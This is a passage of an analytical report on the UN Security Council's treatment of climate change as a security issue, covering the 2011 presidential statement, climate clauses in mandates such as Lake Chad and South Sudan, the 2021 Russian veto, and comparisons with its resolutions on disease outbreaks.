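The Council makes determinations in resolutions, but this was a presidential statement, and it mentions neither Article 39 nor Chapter VII. Even in a resolution, the wording would not have amounted to a determination, because the Council only "expresses its concern" and does not find that a threat exists. The statement uses the phrase "threats to international peace and security" for unnamed dangers that climate change might aggravate, not for climate change itself.

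Headlines could easily give the opposite impression. The UN's press release put the Council's sentence about contextual information at the top and, directly below it, Ban's declaration that climate change "Is a Threat to International Peace and Security", so a hurried reader could take the two for one announcement. *Security Council Won't Take Stand on Climate Change* (Inter Press Service, 2011) had a headline that was misleading in the other direction, since it became less accurate once the Council agreed on its statement that evening.

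### Breakthrough or retreat

Wittig called it "a good day today for climate security", according to Climate Diplomacy's *Climate Security Debate Enters the Security Council*, which conceded that "threat multiplier" would have been clearer than the wording used. Another Climate Diplomacy page went much further, crediting the Council with a "clear statement" that climate change was an issue of top international priority. Nothing in the presidential statement's eight paragraphs supports that. The page also reports that adelphi, a German research organisation, had developed ideas for the statement's scope, so this was partly a judgement on its own work.

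IDOS (2011), a development research institute in Bonn, found that the presidential statement fell well short of Stephen's appeal. The Center for Climate & Security (2011), an American research group, had described such a statement as "a baby step" that still seemed too much for some states. IISD's *UN Security Council Debates Security Impacts of Climate Change* (2011) reported that the Council could not agree that it had a role to play over territory lost to the sea. That is a fair reading of the seventh paragraph, which expresses concern but sets out no action. However, the request to the Secretary-General does give the Council a small role in the conflicts it already handles.

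The sceptics read the wording more accurately. Even the Council's 1992 statement had been blunter about ecological dangers, but it left them to other bodies, whereas in 2011 the Council asked for information for its own use. Britain had not sought a text in 2007, which helped ease Russian and Chinese doubts about holding that year's debate. Four years later, Russia and China agreed to a text. Because any member could have blocked the 2011 statement, it is good evidence of how much the most reluctant governments would accept at the time, but not of what most members believed.

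In a later public statement, which the advocacy website PeaceWomen published in part, the Pacific islands called the presidential statement "a landmark event" and the Council's first explicit acknowledgement of a link between climate change and international peace and security. They then asked again for a special representative.

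## Climate clauses in resolutions on particular conflicts

After the difficult negotiations of 2011, members who wanted the Council to deal with climate change stopped asking for formal debates devoted to it. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and Climate Change* found in 2017 that none had been held in the six years since. Governments instead raised the subject at meetings on wider themes, such as a debate on small island states that New Zealand held in July 2015, or at informal Arria-formula meetings. Climate change eventually got into resolutions when members set aside the general question and wrote climate effects into texts on conflicts the Council was already handling.

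### Lake Chad, 2017

Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Nigeria share the Lake Chad basin. The jihadist group Boko Haram had been fighting there since 2009, and by 2017 north-east Nigeria was at risk of famine. From 2 to 7 March that year, on Britain's initiative, the Council visited all four countries and met governments, displaced people, aid workers and women's organisations. Britain held the Council presidency that month and wanted a resolution before its term ended. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2349 on 31 March.

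Most of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2349 (2017)* concerns Boko Haram, humanitarian aid and the treatment of displaced or captured people. Climate change appears in paragraph 26 of 34, under the heading "Root Causes and Development". There the Council recognises that "climate change and ecological changes among other factors" are harming the region's stability, including through drought, water shortages, spreading desert and food insecurity. It emphasises that governments and the UN need "adequate risk assessments and risk management strategies".

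The Council left out the qualifiers it had used in its 2011 statement ("possible", "may" and "in the long run") and treated the effects of climate change as real and present. But it wrote "stability" instead of "peace and security", and the phrase "among other factors" leaves open how much climate change matters. "Ecological changes" can also include damage that has little to do with warming, such as that caused by overgrazing.

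Assessing the risk might mean working out where a failed rainy season will push herders onto farmland, and managing it might mean sending mediators there before the herders arrive. The Council did not define "adequate" or fund this work. It asked the Secretary-General for a written report within five months on progress under the resolution, and for regular coverage afterwards from the UN's two political offices in the region. This request was firmer than the 2011 request for "contextual information" because it had a deadline and applied to a named place.

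According to Security Council Report, only the United States, then a little over two months into Donald Trump's first term, was uneasy about the climate paragraph. It accepted the paragraph after some changes and co-sponsored the resolution. Russia and China, the main sceptics of 2007 and 2011, did not object to the paragraph when they explained their votes. According to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Peace and security in Africa* (2017), Russia's representative said he voted yes to preserve consensus and because the region's own representatives had found the language acceptable. His complaints were that Britain had rushed the text, and that the text treated a counter-terrorism operation as a conflict and left out foreign interference in Libya.

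These explanations covered the whole resolution, so the reasons for accepting the climate paragraph must partly be inferred. The region's consent probably mattered a great deal, because anyone who objected would have had to dispute how four African governments described their own region. Egypt had delivered the Non-Aligned Movement's warning against encroachment in 2011, but its representative now said that African members of the Council had negotiated with the Lake Chad countries and secured substantive amendments, and that the result stayed within the Council's mandate. Ethiopia's representative said members agreed that the region's security problems and its "climate-change-induced environmental challenges" were connected.

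The complaint about encroachment was also weaker here. The Council was already dealing with Boko Haram, so the paragraph did not add a subject to its agenda. It also required nothing of the large emitters and did not affect the climate negotiations. A government that saw climate change as a development issue could vote for a paragraph under "Development" and still oppose a general resolution.

### The same wording elsewhere

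In January 2018 the Council issued a presidential statement on West Africa and the Sahel that repeated the Lake Chad formula almost word for word. Climate Home News' *Climate change affecting stability across West Africa and Sahel* reported that the Council had identified climate change as "a driver of conflict", and that Resolution 2349 (2017) had linked the shrinking of Lake Chad to the rise of Boko Haram. Both readings go beyond the texts, since the Council had spoken of effects on stability and the resolution does not mention the lake shrinking.

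Resolution 2408 (2018) added similar wording to the Somalia mandate. An analysis on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information site, also lists Mali and Darfur among the places where the Council made similar incremental progress. Some members actively sought these clauses. In June 2021, when Ireland held an elected seat, its parliament, the Oireachtas (2021), heard that the country was working to include climate risk assessments and risk management strategies in peacekeeping mandates "where relevant".

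By January 2026 climate change featured in the work of 11 missions, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies' *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026). The number of resolutions with climate clauses may differ, since the Council may repeat a clause each time it renews a mandate. A clause can also lapse when its mission ends. The UN closed its Darfur operation at the end of 2020 and its Mali operation at the end of 2023.

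After Russia vetoed the general resolution on climate and security in December 2021, Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) reported a fear that India, Russia and China would resist climate clauses in resolutions on particular conflicts more firmly, partly to avoid setting precedents for another general resolution. But Russia had just offered a rival draft on the Sahel that mentioned environmental matters. The United States later posed the strongest challenge to the clauses.

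### Advisers in the field

The Climate Security Mechanism, a joint UN team that began in 2018, does some of the practical work. SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, credits Sweden, then an elected Council member, with prompting its creation. The UN's political affairs department, development programme and environment programme set it up, and the peacekeeping department joined later. Donor governments pay for it through a pooled fund, so it does not need a Council vote. After the 2021 veto, SIPRI pointed out that no permanent member could block this kind of work. The mechanism's partners have extended it to the end of 2028, according to the Climate Security Mechanism (2025).

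The mechanism supports ten adviser posts, seven in UN missions and three in regional organisations. The post covering the Horn of Africa was vacant at the end of 2025. Another is at the Pacific Islands Forum secretariat, which got its adviser in June 2025. The Pacific states had asked the Council in 2011 for a special representative, but it never appointed one.

Floods in South Sudan affected 1.35 million people in 2025, according to the Climate Security Mechanism's *CSM Annual Progress Report* (2026). The UN mission had identified 304 areas of high ground for its flood response, but armed conflict affected a fifth of these areas. People crowded into the rest, and local clashes followed. As part of risk assessment, the climate adviser's team mapped the high ground, and the mission used the mapping when deciding where to send patrols and mediators. In Iraq, where floods carry landmines into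 farmland, the UN mission supported flood mapping to guide mine clearance.

Somalia has had a climate adviser since 2020. In recent years the adviser, Christophe Hodder, has focused on getting climate considerations into national plans and attracting funding. The mechanism helped arrange the first visit to Somalia by the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, and the fund committed $100 million. Hodder's office also supported a water storage scheme at Jowhar and a dialogue between communities in Mataban. Much of this is development work, which the Group of 77 had wanted to keep out of the Council's hands. In Somalia the government cooperated with the work, and the Council made no decision on climate policy.

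It is harder to say whether any of this has reduced violence. The mechanism's report, which includes an appeal for continued funding, mostly lists outputs, such as 40 risk assessments and political analyses in 2025 and more than 1,400 practitioners and policymakers reached by training and tools. South Sudan is the most persuasive example because the maps influenced where patrols went, but even there nobody can tell how many clashes would have occurred without the maps.

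### What the clauses do in law

None of these clauses is a determination that climate change threatens the peace. In Resolution 2349 the Council reaffirms that terrorism is "one of the most serious threats to international peace and security", and mentions climate change only as one factor affecting stability. The Council would have regarded Boko Haram as a threat even without drought, and the resolution gives no basis for treating drought alone as one.

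Resolution 2349 does not invoke Chapter VII, but some resolutions that mention climate or environmental effects do. According to the United Nations' *(Resumed) Sudan and South Sudan* (2025), the Council acted under Chapter VII when it renewed the peacekeeping force in Abyei, an area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim. In its resolutions on South Sudan, the Council has also regularly determined that the situation there threatens peace in the region. One could argue that this "situation" includes the floods and droughts described elsewhere in the text. But the Council uses its Chapter VII powers in these cases to authorise peacekeepers to protect civilians, and it has never used them to regulate emissions.

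Not every paragraph of a Chapter VII resolution is binding, either. States generally have to comply when the Council "decides" something, but when it "recognises" an effect or "emphasises" a need, it is stating a view or making a recommendation. A request to the Secretary-General or a mission has more practical force because UN staff have to act on it, but it does not oblige any government to change its climate policy.

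The Tadić judges' reasoning about civil wars suggests that repetition still gives the climate clauses some value as a precedent. By repeating them, the Council has built up support for the narrower proposition that climate effects can worsen instability in a conflict it is already dealing with. Sponsors of wording on artificial intelligence could use the same method, but it would likewise support only the claim that AI can worsen instability in such conflicts.

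### American redrafting since 2025

The Council renews most mission mandates about once a year, and it must agree to each clause again every time. One member, known as the penholder, writes the first draft. The United States is the penholder for South Sudan and Abyei, and since Trump returned to office in January 2025 it has used that position to change the climate wording.

The United States began removing references to climate change in spring 2025, when it replaced them with "environmental change" or "natural disasters" in the draft resolution on South Sudan. European members, Panama, South Korea, Guyana and the three African members resisted, according to Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2025). The United States restored the earlier climate language, and the Council adopted Resolution 2779 that May.

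The defenders had less success with Abyei in November. The United States removed one reference to climate change from its draft and changed another to "environmental and seasonal factors". The African members and Guyana strongly supported keeping the old language, and others pointed to the effect of severe flooding on the area's stability. But Security Council Report's *UN Interim Security Force for Abyei* (2025) found that the final draft did not fully restore that language. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained on Resolution 2802, but they said they objected to benchmarks that the United States had attached to the force's future.

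When the South Sudan mandate came up again in April 2026, the American draft referred to "environmental change, flooding and drought". France, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and others asked for "climate change" back, but this time the United States kept its wording. Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2026) describes other disputes in the same negotiation. The United States wanted to cut the troop ceiling from 17,000 to 7,000, and members settled on 12,500. They also restored references to advisers on gender and child protection. The Council adopted Resolution 2820 by 13 votes, with China and Russia abstaining.

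The United States has weakened the language in two mandates it drafts, though in one case only on the second attempt. These two cases do not show that the wording has gone from the mandates of all 11 missions. The drafters of a Somalia resolution also cut thematic language in December 2025, but Security Council Report's *Somalia* (2025) gives the women, peace and security agenda and international humanitarian law as examples, not climate change.

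In 2007 and 2011, Russia and China argued that climate change belonged to other bodies. The United States has instead kept floods and drought in a Council resolution but removed the words linking them to climate change. The Danish institute considers the Trump administration a bigger obstacle than the older sceptics, and notes that China has increasingly acknowledged climate-related security risks, especially those that African governments raise.

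The new wording is a weaker precedent because it no longer commits the Council to the view that climate change contributes to instability in South Sudan. The United States can also present "environmental change" in its next draft as language that members have already accepted. For a peacekeeper planning patrols around a flooded road, though, "flooding" may be as useful as "climate change". The Danish institute suggests naming concrete risks where that would make agreement easier, and advises supporters to protect existing mandates rather than seek another general resolution.

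### The end of the Somalia mission

The UN's political mission in Somalia closed on 31 October 2026. Xinhua's *UN political mission in Somalia to cease operations* (2026) reported that the Somali government had requested the closure, which followed a two-year transition. The mission's functions were to pass to Somali institutions and the UN country team, the group of UN agencies working there. A separate African Union mission remains and supports operations against the armed group al-Shabaab.

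Climate work in Somalia could continue after the political mission ends, because the Climate Security Mechanism lists its adviser there under both the mission and the office of the resident coordinator, who leads the country team. In Iraq, by contrast, the UN mission closed at the end of 2025, and the mechanism now lists the adviser's post as inactive. Funding is also uncertain. The Climate Security Mechanism Joint Steering Committee (2026), which represents donor governments, called for "continued and predictable support" for the advisers as resources tightened.

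The closure weakens the link between this work and the Council. An adviser in the resident coordinator's office can still help Somalia plan for drought or apply for climate finance, but is no longer part of a mission whose mandate the Council writes and renews. The Council can still put climate wording into its resolutions on the African Union force, but without its own political mission in Somalia to carry out what it asks for.

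## The draft resolution vetoed in December 2021

While some members were adding climate clauses to mission mandates, others resumed general debates on climate change. On 11 July 2018 Sweden convened the Council's first formal debate devoted to the subject since 2011. The Dominican Republic held an open debate on climate-related disasters in January 2019, Germany and Niger each held a debate in 2020, and Britain held another in February 2021. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2021) notes that these five meetings outnumbered those of the previous 11 years. Climate change was still not a standing agenda item, so each debate depended on a member choosing the subject for its month as president.

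Members had also begun to ask for more than debates. In January 2019 Britain, France, Germany, Belgium, Peru and Poland called for a UN "clearing house" to collect data on places where climate change might worsen conflict, and France wanted a yearly report from the Secretary-General. Only Russia explicitly opposed giving the UN new capabilities, according to BusinessGreen's *UN security council members mount new push to address climate threat*.

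### The German draft of 2020

While campaigning for a Council seat, Germany had promised to make climate and security a priority. In 2020 it spent several weeks drafting a thematic resolution with nine other members: Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Estonia, France, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Their ten votes would have been enough to adopt it if no permanent member vetoed it, but China, Russia and the United States all opposed it.

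The United States, in the last year of Donald Trump's first term, was the firmest opponent. Its ambassador, Kelly Craft, reportedly indicated that Washington had ordered the mission to block any thematic text on the subject. Pradhan, Eberle and Gowan (2021) report in *Can the UN Security Council Agree on a Climate Security Resolution?*, a Crisis Group analysis, that American officials made clear they would use the veto, and that South Africa, then an elected member, seemed to fear that the Council would eventually try to legislate on the environment. Germany shelved the draft well before its debate on 24 July 2020, so no veto was cast.

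Germany did keep one element of the draft, an informal expert group on climate and security, which the ten supporters announced in August 2020 and which did not need a vote. China and Russia objected that the group had no formal standing, and the founders agreed to call it a group "of Members of the Security Council" instead of one of the Council. It first met that November to discuss Somalia. Russia attended as an observer and did not join.

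### The negotiations of 2021

The United States reversed its position after Joe Biden became president in January 2021, and it joined the expert group that March. Ireland and Niger, the group's co-chairs that year, revived the German text and circulated a first version after a debate that Ireland hosted on 23 September. Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) describes the only round of negotiations, held on 11 October. Twelve members supported the text and asked only for minor adjustments. China voiced "strong reservations", and Russia said it would not engage any further.

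On 29 November the sponsors put the draft under a silence procedure, in which members accept a text unless one objects by a deadline. China, India and Russia objected in nearly identical letters. They wrote that there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns", and that the climate convention, with its near-universal membership, was the proper forum.

Ireland and Niger met Russia several times over the following week, apparently to persuade it rather than to renegotiate. But they made one concession, removing a request that the Secretary-General consider appointing a special representative for climate-related security risks. The Pacific islands had been asking for that post since 2011. By then the text was considerably milder than Germany's draft.

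| Subject | German draft, 2020 | Irish and Nigerien draft, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's report | Within six months, then every two years | One report within 24 months, on places already on the Council's agenda |
| Special representative | Requested | Removed |
| Climate advisers in the field | The Secretary-General to identify advisers, with access to mission leaders | Deployment encouraged "as appropriate" |

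### The text, paragraph by paragraph

Ireland and Niger opened the final text, the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution S/2021/990* (2021), by recalling the presidential statement of 2011. They then listed places for which the Council had already adopted climate wording, including Lake Chad, Somalia, Cyprus and Iraq, using clauses on particular conflicts to support a general resolution. As usual, they acknowledged the climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement as the primary forums for negotiating a response. They left out the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which rich countries must do more, although the Council had recalled it in 2011.

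The draft's boldest claim, midway through the preamble, would have had the Council acknowledge that floods, drought, rising seas and other effects of climate change "can lead to" water scarcity, food insecurity and displacement. These could in turn cause social tension, "exacerbating, prolonging or contributing to the risk of future conflicts", and "posing a key risk to global peace, security, and stability".

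This wording went further than the 2011 statement, in which climate change might "in the long run" aggravate "certain existing threats". The sponsors dropped the distant time frame and allowed that climate change could contribute to new conflicts. They still hedged the whole causal chain with "can" and "potentially". Elsewhere in the preamble, they called climate change a "risk multiplier" in fragile countries, a slightly softer term than "threat multiplier".

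Most of the draft's 17 numbered paragraphs concern information. In paragraph 1, the Council would have expressed its intention to take account of conflict analysis that covers climate. In paragraph 2, it would have asked the Secretary-General to integrate climate-related security risk "as a central component" into the UN's conflict-prevention strategies, the request that Russia attacked most directly. A UN team working on tensions between herders and farmers would then have been expected to examine rainfall and grazing routes routinely, whereas previously this depended on the mission's mandate or its staff's interest.

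Paragraph 3 requests the report, with recommendations, within 24 months. The sponsors limited it to countries and regions already on the Council's agenda, which would have excluded most of the world and probably most of the small islands. Paragraph 4 extends the same approach to mission planning, humanitarian work and the Secretary-General's regular reports, and calls for better data. Paragraphs 5 and 9 encourage cooperation with scientists, and paragraph 6 offers UN mediators for climate-related disputes.

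The sponsors chose cautious verbs for the paragraphs on missions. Paragraph 7 "encourages" peacekeeping operations, political missions and UN country teams to include climate in their analysis, but only "within their existing mandates". Paragraph 8 would have had the Secretary-General check that peacekeeping staff had suitable training "within existing resources", meaning without new money. Paragraph 10 calls for coordination with host countries. Paragraph 11 welcomes the climate adviser in Somalia and encourages similar posts elsewhere, and paragraph 13 asks missions to manage their own environmental impact.

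The remaining paragraphs cover civil society, the informal expert group, regional organisations and the UN's Peacebuilding Commission. The Council would have "decided" only to "remain actively seized of this matter" (paragraph 17). This is a standard closing line, but it mattered more than usual here because the sponsors wanted the Council to discuss climate regularly and the opponents did not want it to become a permanent subject.

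### Whether the draft invoked Chapter VII

The draft resolution vetoed in December 2021 mentions neither Chapter VII nor Article 39. Niger's ambassador, who was presiding, did not refer to either when he called the vote or announced the result. The United Nations' press summary, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, states twice that the Council voted under Chapter VII. But the summary also gives the number of co-sponsors as 131 in one place and 113 in others, so it is a poor guide to legal detail.

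The draft did not call climate change a threat to the peace, although some news coverage said it did. Its wording was "key risk", as quoted by the Planetary Security Initiative (2021). The sponsors did use the word "threat" in a few places. For example, they welcomed regional responses to "climate-related security threats" and wanted the UN to include climate factors when it assesses threats to peace and security. But the Council would not have determined in any paragraph that climate change was itself such a threat. The strongest wording on small islands losing territory was that the loss "may have implications for international peace and security".

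The confusion is understandable, because supporters used stronger language in their speeches than in the draft. After the vote, Geraldine Byrne Nason of Ireland called the instability caused by climate change a "real and present threat" to international peace and security, and Estonia's representative called the effects of climate change a "clear and serious threat". Russia's concern about Chapter VII was also more about the future than about this text. Dmitry Polyanskiy, its deputy ambassador, had told reporters on 30 November that bringing climate to the Council and trying to use Chapter VII "might be very dangerous". Nobody had proposed using Chapter VII, but the draft would have made climate change an established subject of the Council's work.

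### The vote and the co-sponsors

The Council voted on the draft on 13 December 2021. The official record, the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), lists 12 votes in favour, two against (Russia and India) and one abstention (China). Only Russia's vote was a veto, since elected members such as India do not have one.

The draft had 113 co-sponsors, nine of them on the Council: Estonia, Ireland, Mexico, Niger, Norway, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Crisis Group ranked this as the second-highest total for any draft in the Council's history, after the 134 states that backed a resolution on Ebola in 2014. Some governments tried to sign after the deadline. The co-sponsors included almost two thirds of Latin American and Caribbean states and 26 of the 54 African states. They also included Qatar, which in 2007 had called the Council the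 wrong instrument for addressing climate change, but not Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan or South Africa.

France, Kenya and Vietnam voted for the draft without co-sponsoring it. France had worried that a veto would set back the subject. Martin Kimani of Kenya told the Council that adopting the draft without broad agreement carried a "profound risk", and that the opponents had made important arguments the sponsors could have included. Crisis Group linked Kenya's refusal to co-sponsor to the climate summit in Glasgow a month earlier, where rich countries had offered developing countries less money than those countries had hoped for. Vietnam's representative praised the text but regretted the lack of consensus.

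Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, asked about "the 80 countries that did not support" the draft. Eighty is the number of UN members that did not co-sponsor it, including France, Kenya and Vietnam, which voted yes, so the figure is weak evidence of how many governments were opposed. Co-sponsoring is also easy, so 113 signatures do not prove that 113 governments cared a great deal about the outcome.

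### The rival text on the Sahel

On 9 December Russia circulated an alternative text on the Sahel, with the support of China and India. Security Council Report describes it as a draft presidential statement, but all three governments called it a draft resolution at the meeting. Russia took most of the wording from texts the Council had already agreed, including the 2017 Lake Chad resolution. The draft also referred to the effects of "environmental deterioration, including climate change" on stability.

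Russia was willing to name climate change, alongside terrorism and poverty, as a source of instability in one region the same day Niger held an open debate to build support for the general resolution. Many members saw Russia's text as a ploy to divert attention, though Kenya said it would engage with it. According to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022), the Council had abandoned the negotiations by the end of the year.

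### The objections and the sponsors' answers

Nebenzia objected mainly that the draft would create a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and security. He argued that conflicts have different causes in different places, and that a general focus on climate would draw attention away from those causes, including the legacy of colonial rule and foreign military interventions. He also doubted that peacekeepers could assess the effects of climate change after a short training course. Because climate change affects every country, he called the approach a "ticking time bomb" that could be used to put almost any state on the Council's agenda.

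Byrne Nason had answered part of this before the vote. She said the draft concerned climate risks affecting conflicts already on the Council's agenda, "no more, no less". The text mostly supports her, since it limits the report to those conflicts and keeps missions within their existing mandates. But the preamble also urges the Council to heed early warnings of situations that "may deteriorate into armed conflicts", and such situations could arise anywhere. Russia had some reason to expect that sponsors of later drafts would ask for more, though a procedural vote can already put a country on the agenda over Russia's objection.

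T.S. Tirumurti of India objected to moving climate decisions from the climate convention, where all states negotiate and decide by consensus, to the Council, where several members were among the main historical emitters. If the Council took over, he said, a handful of governments would have "a free hand" over climate policy. He accused developed countries of using security to hide their failure to deliver on climate finance, and said they should provide $1 trillion. The Group of 77 had made the same encroachment argument in 2007, but Tirumurti put more emphasis on the money that rich countries had promised and not paid.

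The draft gave the Council no say over emissions or climate finance, so India was objecting to a power the sponsors had not sought. Linda Thomas-Greenfield of the United States said Council action would reinforce the Paris Agreement, and that only the Council could build climate risk into peacekeeping. Abdou Abarry of Niger defended the draft by asking why the Council had adopted resolutions on Covid-19 when the World Health Organization was capable of dealing with the pandemic.

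Tirumurti asked what the Council could achieve that the climate convention could not. That question was harder to dismiss, and Kimani, who had voted yes, asked much the same thing. Kimani wondered what had changed since Glasgow, where some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed weaker commitments. He also wanted the Council to have the "moral courage" to deal with the major emitters if it was going to deal with wars that climate change made worse. The sponsors offered better information about conflicts, which would help UN missions but would not slow climate change.

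Zhang Jun of China took a milder position. He accepted that climate change could affect peace and security, and wanted the Council to keep addressing it in particular countries. But he said that how it turned into security risks was "far from clear", and that droughts, floods and food shortages were more direct sources of tension. He also complained that the sponsors had neglected common but differentiated responsibilities, which could give developed countries new excuses. If the Council was serious, he said, it should set up a mechanism to monitor whether developed countries kept their promises. Crisis Group read this proposal as a dig at the draft's Western supporters. It also reported that Council members had warned China that a no vote would damage its image as a leader on climate, which may help explain why China abstained after objecting firmly in November.

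### The evidence on climate and conflict

Byrne Nason told the Council that there was "compelling" data linking climate change to insecurity, and that the Council needed to "better understand this link". Researchers would probably agree more readily with the second statement.

*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, by Katharine Mach and colleagues (Nature, 2019), is the best-known attempt to establish what specialists agree on. They interviewed about a dozen leading social scientists and had them rank the influences on armed conflict, rather than running a new statistical test. According to Security Council Report's summary, the influences most associated with conflict risk were low socioeconomic development, weak states, inequality between groups and a history of conflict. Climate variability or change ranked low "across experience to date".

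This ranking undermines the claim that there is no scientific basis for a link, since the experts counted climate among the influences on conflict. But it also makes "key risk" difficult to defend as a description of the past. The sponsors could reply that they were writing about future conflicts, while the experts were ranking causes of earlier ones in a world that had warmed less. That is reasonable, but it makes the case depend on forecasts, which the opponents were least willing to accept.

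Statistical studies have produced conflicting results. A 2017 review by Kendra Sakaguchi and colleagues found that 62.3 per cent of studies associated climate variables with higher levels of conflict. That count doesn't measure the size of the effect, and journals may be more likely to publish positive findings. An association between hot years and violence also doesn't show how one leads to the other. In 2021 Mach and Caroline Kraan still found only limited understanding of whether the connection runs through agriculture, economic shocks, disasters or migration. Zhang therefore had good reason to call the process unclear, but uncertainty about how climate change contributes to conflict is not evidence that it doesn't.

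Later work has strengthened the more modest claim that climate change is a risk multiplier. A Danish policy brief posted on ReliefWeb in November 2024 cited research from that year by Florian Krampe and colleagues. It reported mounting evidence that climate change affects security by contributing to wider social and ecological risks, including land degradation, lost livelihoods, food insecurity and displacement. This evidence would not satisfy a government that wanted proof that climate change caused a particular war.

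Most of the draft asked for analysis, so the state of the evidence was arguably a better reason to adopt it than to reject it. Russia objected that UN political staff would do that analysis badly. The sponsors could have addressed this objection more directly by assigning the main report to independent scientists, but Russia probably would not have dropped its opposition in return.

### Whether forcing the vote was a mistake

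Ireland and Niger knew they might lose. Russia had apparently indicated in private that it would veto the draft, though neither Russia nor China announced its position in advance. France urged Ireland to avoid a showdown, while the United States seems to have favoured a tougher line. Crisis Group's *Time for the UN Security Council to Act on Climate Security* (2021), published six days before the vote, urged states to back the draft "notwithstanding a possible veto", to improve its chances and encourage discussion.

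De Coning and Krampe (2021) supported the aims of the draft but considered it mainly symbolic, though important, and the veto predictable. In *Russia’s ‘nyet’ does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, a commentary published by their institutes, NUPI in Norway and SIPRI in Sweden, they shared the fear that the confrontation would harden resistance to climate clauses in resolutions on particular countries. They also thought the two sides had been talking past each other. Earlier that month Russia had accepted a decision on climate cooperation in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which suggested to them that it could engage on the subject in another setting.

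The sponsors had a practical reason not to wait, since Niger's term on the Council ended that month and Brazil, another sceptic, was about to join. In October Pradhan and colleagues had noted that Russia had never vetoed a thematic resolution, so there was some hope that it would abstain if China did. They added that if Russia or China objected in principle, concessions on particular ideas would hardly move them. That seems to be what happened, since removing the special representative from the draft changed nothing. If Russia would not have accepted any general text, waiting would have gained the sponsors little.

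The aftermath was less damaging than de Coning and Krampe had feared. Security Council Report found at the end of 2022 that climate wording had largely survived in the mandates of peace operations. However, a few members had blocked several presidential statements over climate language that year. Brazil's arrival on the Council and worsening relations after Russia invaded Ukraine probably contributed, so not all of this can be blamed on the vote.

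The vote gave the sponsors a public list of supporters and showed that Russia, not China, had been willing to use the veto. It also removed some ambiguity that had helped the sponsors, because reluctant governments could previously believe that a general resolution would eventually pass with the right wording. Russia faced few consequences for its veto, as the General Assembly did not begin requiring a debate after each one until April 2022.

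### The thematic effort since the veto

De Coning and Krampe expected the veto to delay a thematic resolution by "another year or two". Five years later the Council still has not adopted one. Some diplomats suggested taking a similar text to the General Assembly, an idea France had raised before. Crisis Group thought this could allow a broader survey of the problem but warned that Assembly resolutions usually attract less attention and can be bland.

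The Council continued to debate climate and security, but less often. It held three open debates on the subject in 2021 and only one formal meeting in 2022, which Gabon convened that October on Africa. Members also held two Arria-formula meetings in 2022, and discussion turned increasingly to money. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates cited UN figures showing that highly fragile countries received $2.10 of climate finance per person, compared with $162 in non-fragile developing countries. Brazil worried that linking climate to security would divert scarce funds from poor but peaceful countries to countries in conflict.

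By early 2023 some of the Council's advisers had given up on a general resolution. Global Observatory's *Climate Change in the Security Council* (2023), also published by the Planetary Security Initiative (2023), contrasted the failures of 2020 and 2021 with progress on particular regions and advised members against another omnibus resolution. In June that year the United Arab Emirates held a ministerial open debate on how climate change affects the work of UN missions, according to the UAE Mission to the UN's *UN Security Council Ministerial Open Debate on Climate Change, Peace and Security*. This subject was narrower than the general link between climate and conflict, and closer to what China had said it could accept.

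Moe noted in *From silos to synergies* (November 2024) that the Council had neither a climate security resolution nor a dedicated budget for the subject. Trump returned to office two months later, and a thematic draft would now probably face American as well as Russian opposition. In January 2026 the Danish Institute for International Studies advised against a new attempt, citing that political climate and funding cuts.

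In November 2026 the United Kingdom appointed its own special envoy for the security threats of climate change (ABC News, *UK names a climate security envoy*, 2026). The Council has never asked for an equivalent post at the UN.

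## Ebola and Covid-19: disease outbreaks before the Council

Niger defended the vetoed climate draft by pointing to the Council's resolutions on Covid-19. Disease is a useful comparison because a virus, like climate change, has no hostile actor behind it whom the Council could order to stop. Even so, in September 2014 the Council determined that an Ebola outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. It used weaker language for HIV/AIDS in 2000 and for Covid-19 in 2020.

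| | HIV/AIDS | Ebola | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 1308, July 2000 | 2177, September 2014 | 2532, July 2020 |
| Introductory verb | "Stressing" | "Determining" | "Considering" |
| Wording on security | "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" |
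| Main action | Prevention training for peacekeepers | Appeals for aid and open borders | A demand for ceasefires |
| Vote | Unanimous | Unanimous | Unanimous |

In each resolution, the wording on security is in the preamble, where the Council gives its reasons. The numbered paragraphs that follow, known as the operative part, set out what the Council asks or orders. None of the three texts mentions Chapter VII or Article 39.

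### HIV/AIDS: a resolution about peacekeepers

The United States sponsored Resolution 1308, which followed the January 2000 debate that supporters of the first climate debate later cited as a model. According to United Nations (2000), it was the Council's first resolution on a health issue.

The UN Security Council was cautious about its own role in its resolution on AIDS, *Resolution 1308 (2000)* (2000). In the preamble, it emphasised the "important roles" of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, much as it did for climate change in 2011. The operative part deals almost entirely with peacekeepers. The Council expressed concern about their health, asked the Secretary-General to improve their training on preventing the disease, and encouraged governments to offer their troops voluntary and confidential testing. Even governments that thought AIDS belonged to other bodies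 had little reason to object to the Council protecting its own peacekeepers.

The Council returned to HIV/AIDS in June 2011, six weeks before Germany's climate debate. By then the epidemic had caused more than 60 million infections and 25 million deaths, according to the new resolution, as cited in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council’s Mandate to Address* (Pobjie, 2021). The Council still did not call the disease a threat to international peace and security, so the number of deaths cannot have determined its choice of words.

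### Why the members agreed on Ebola

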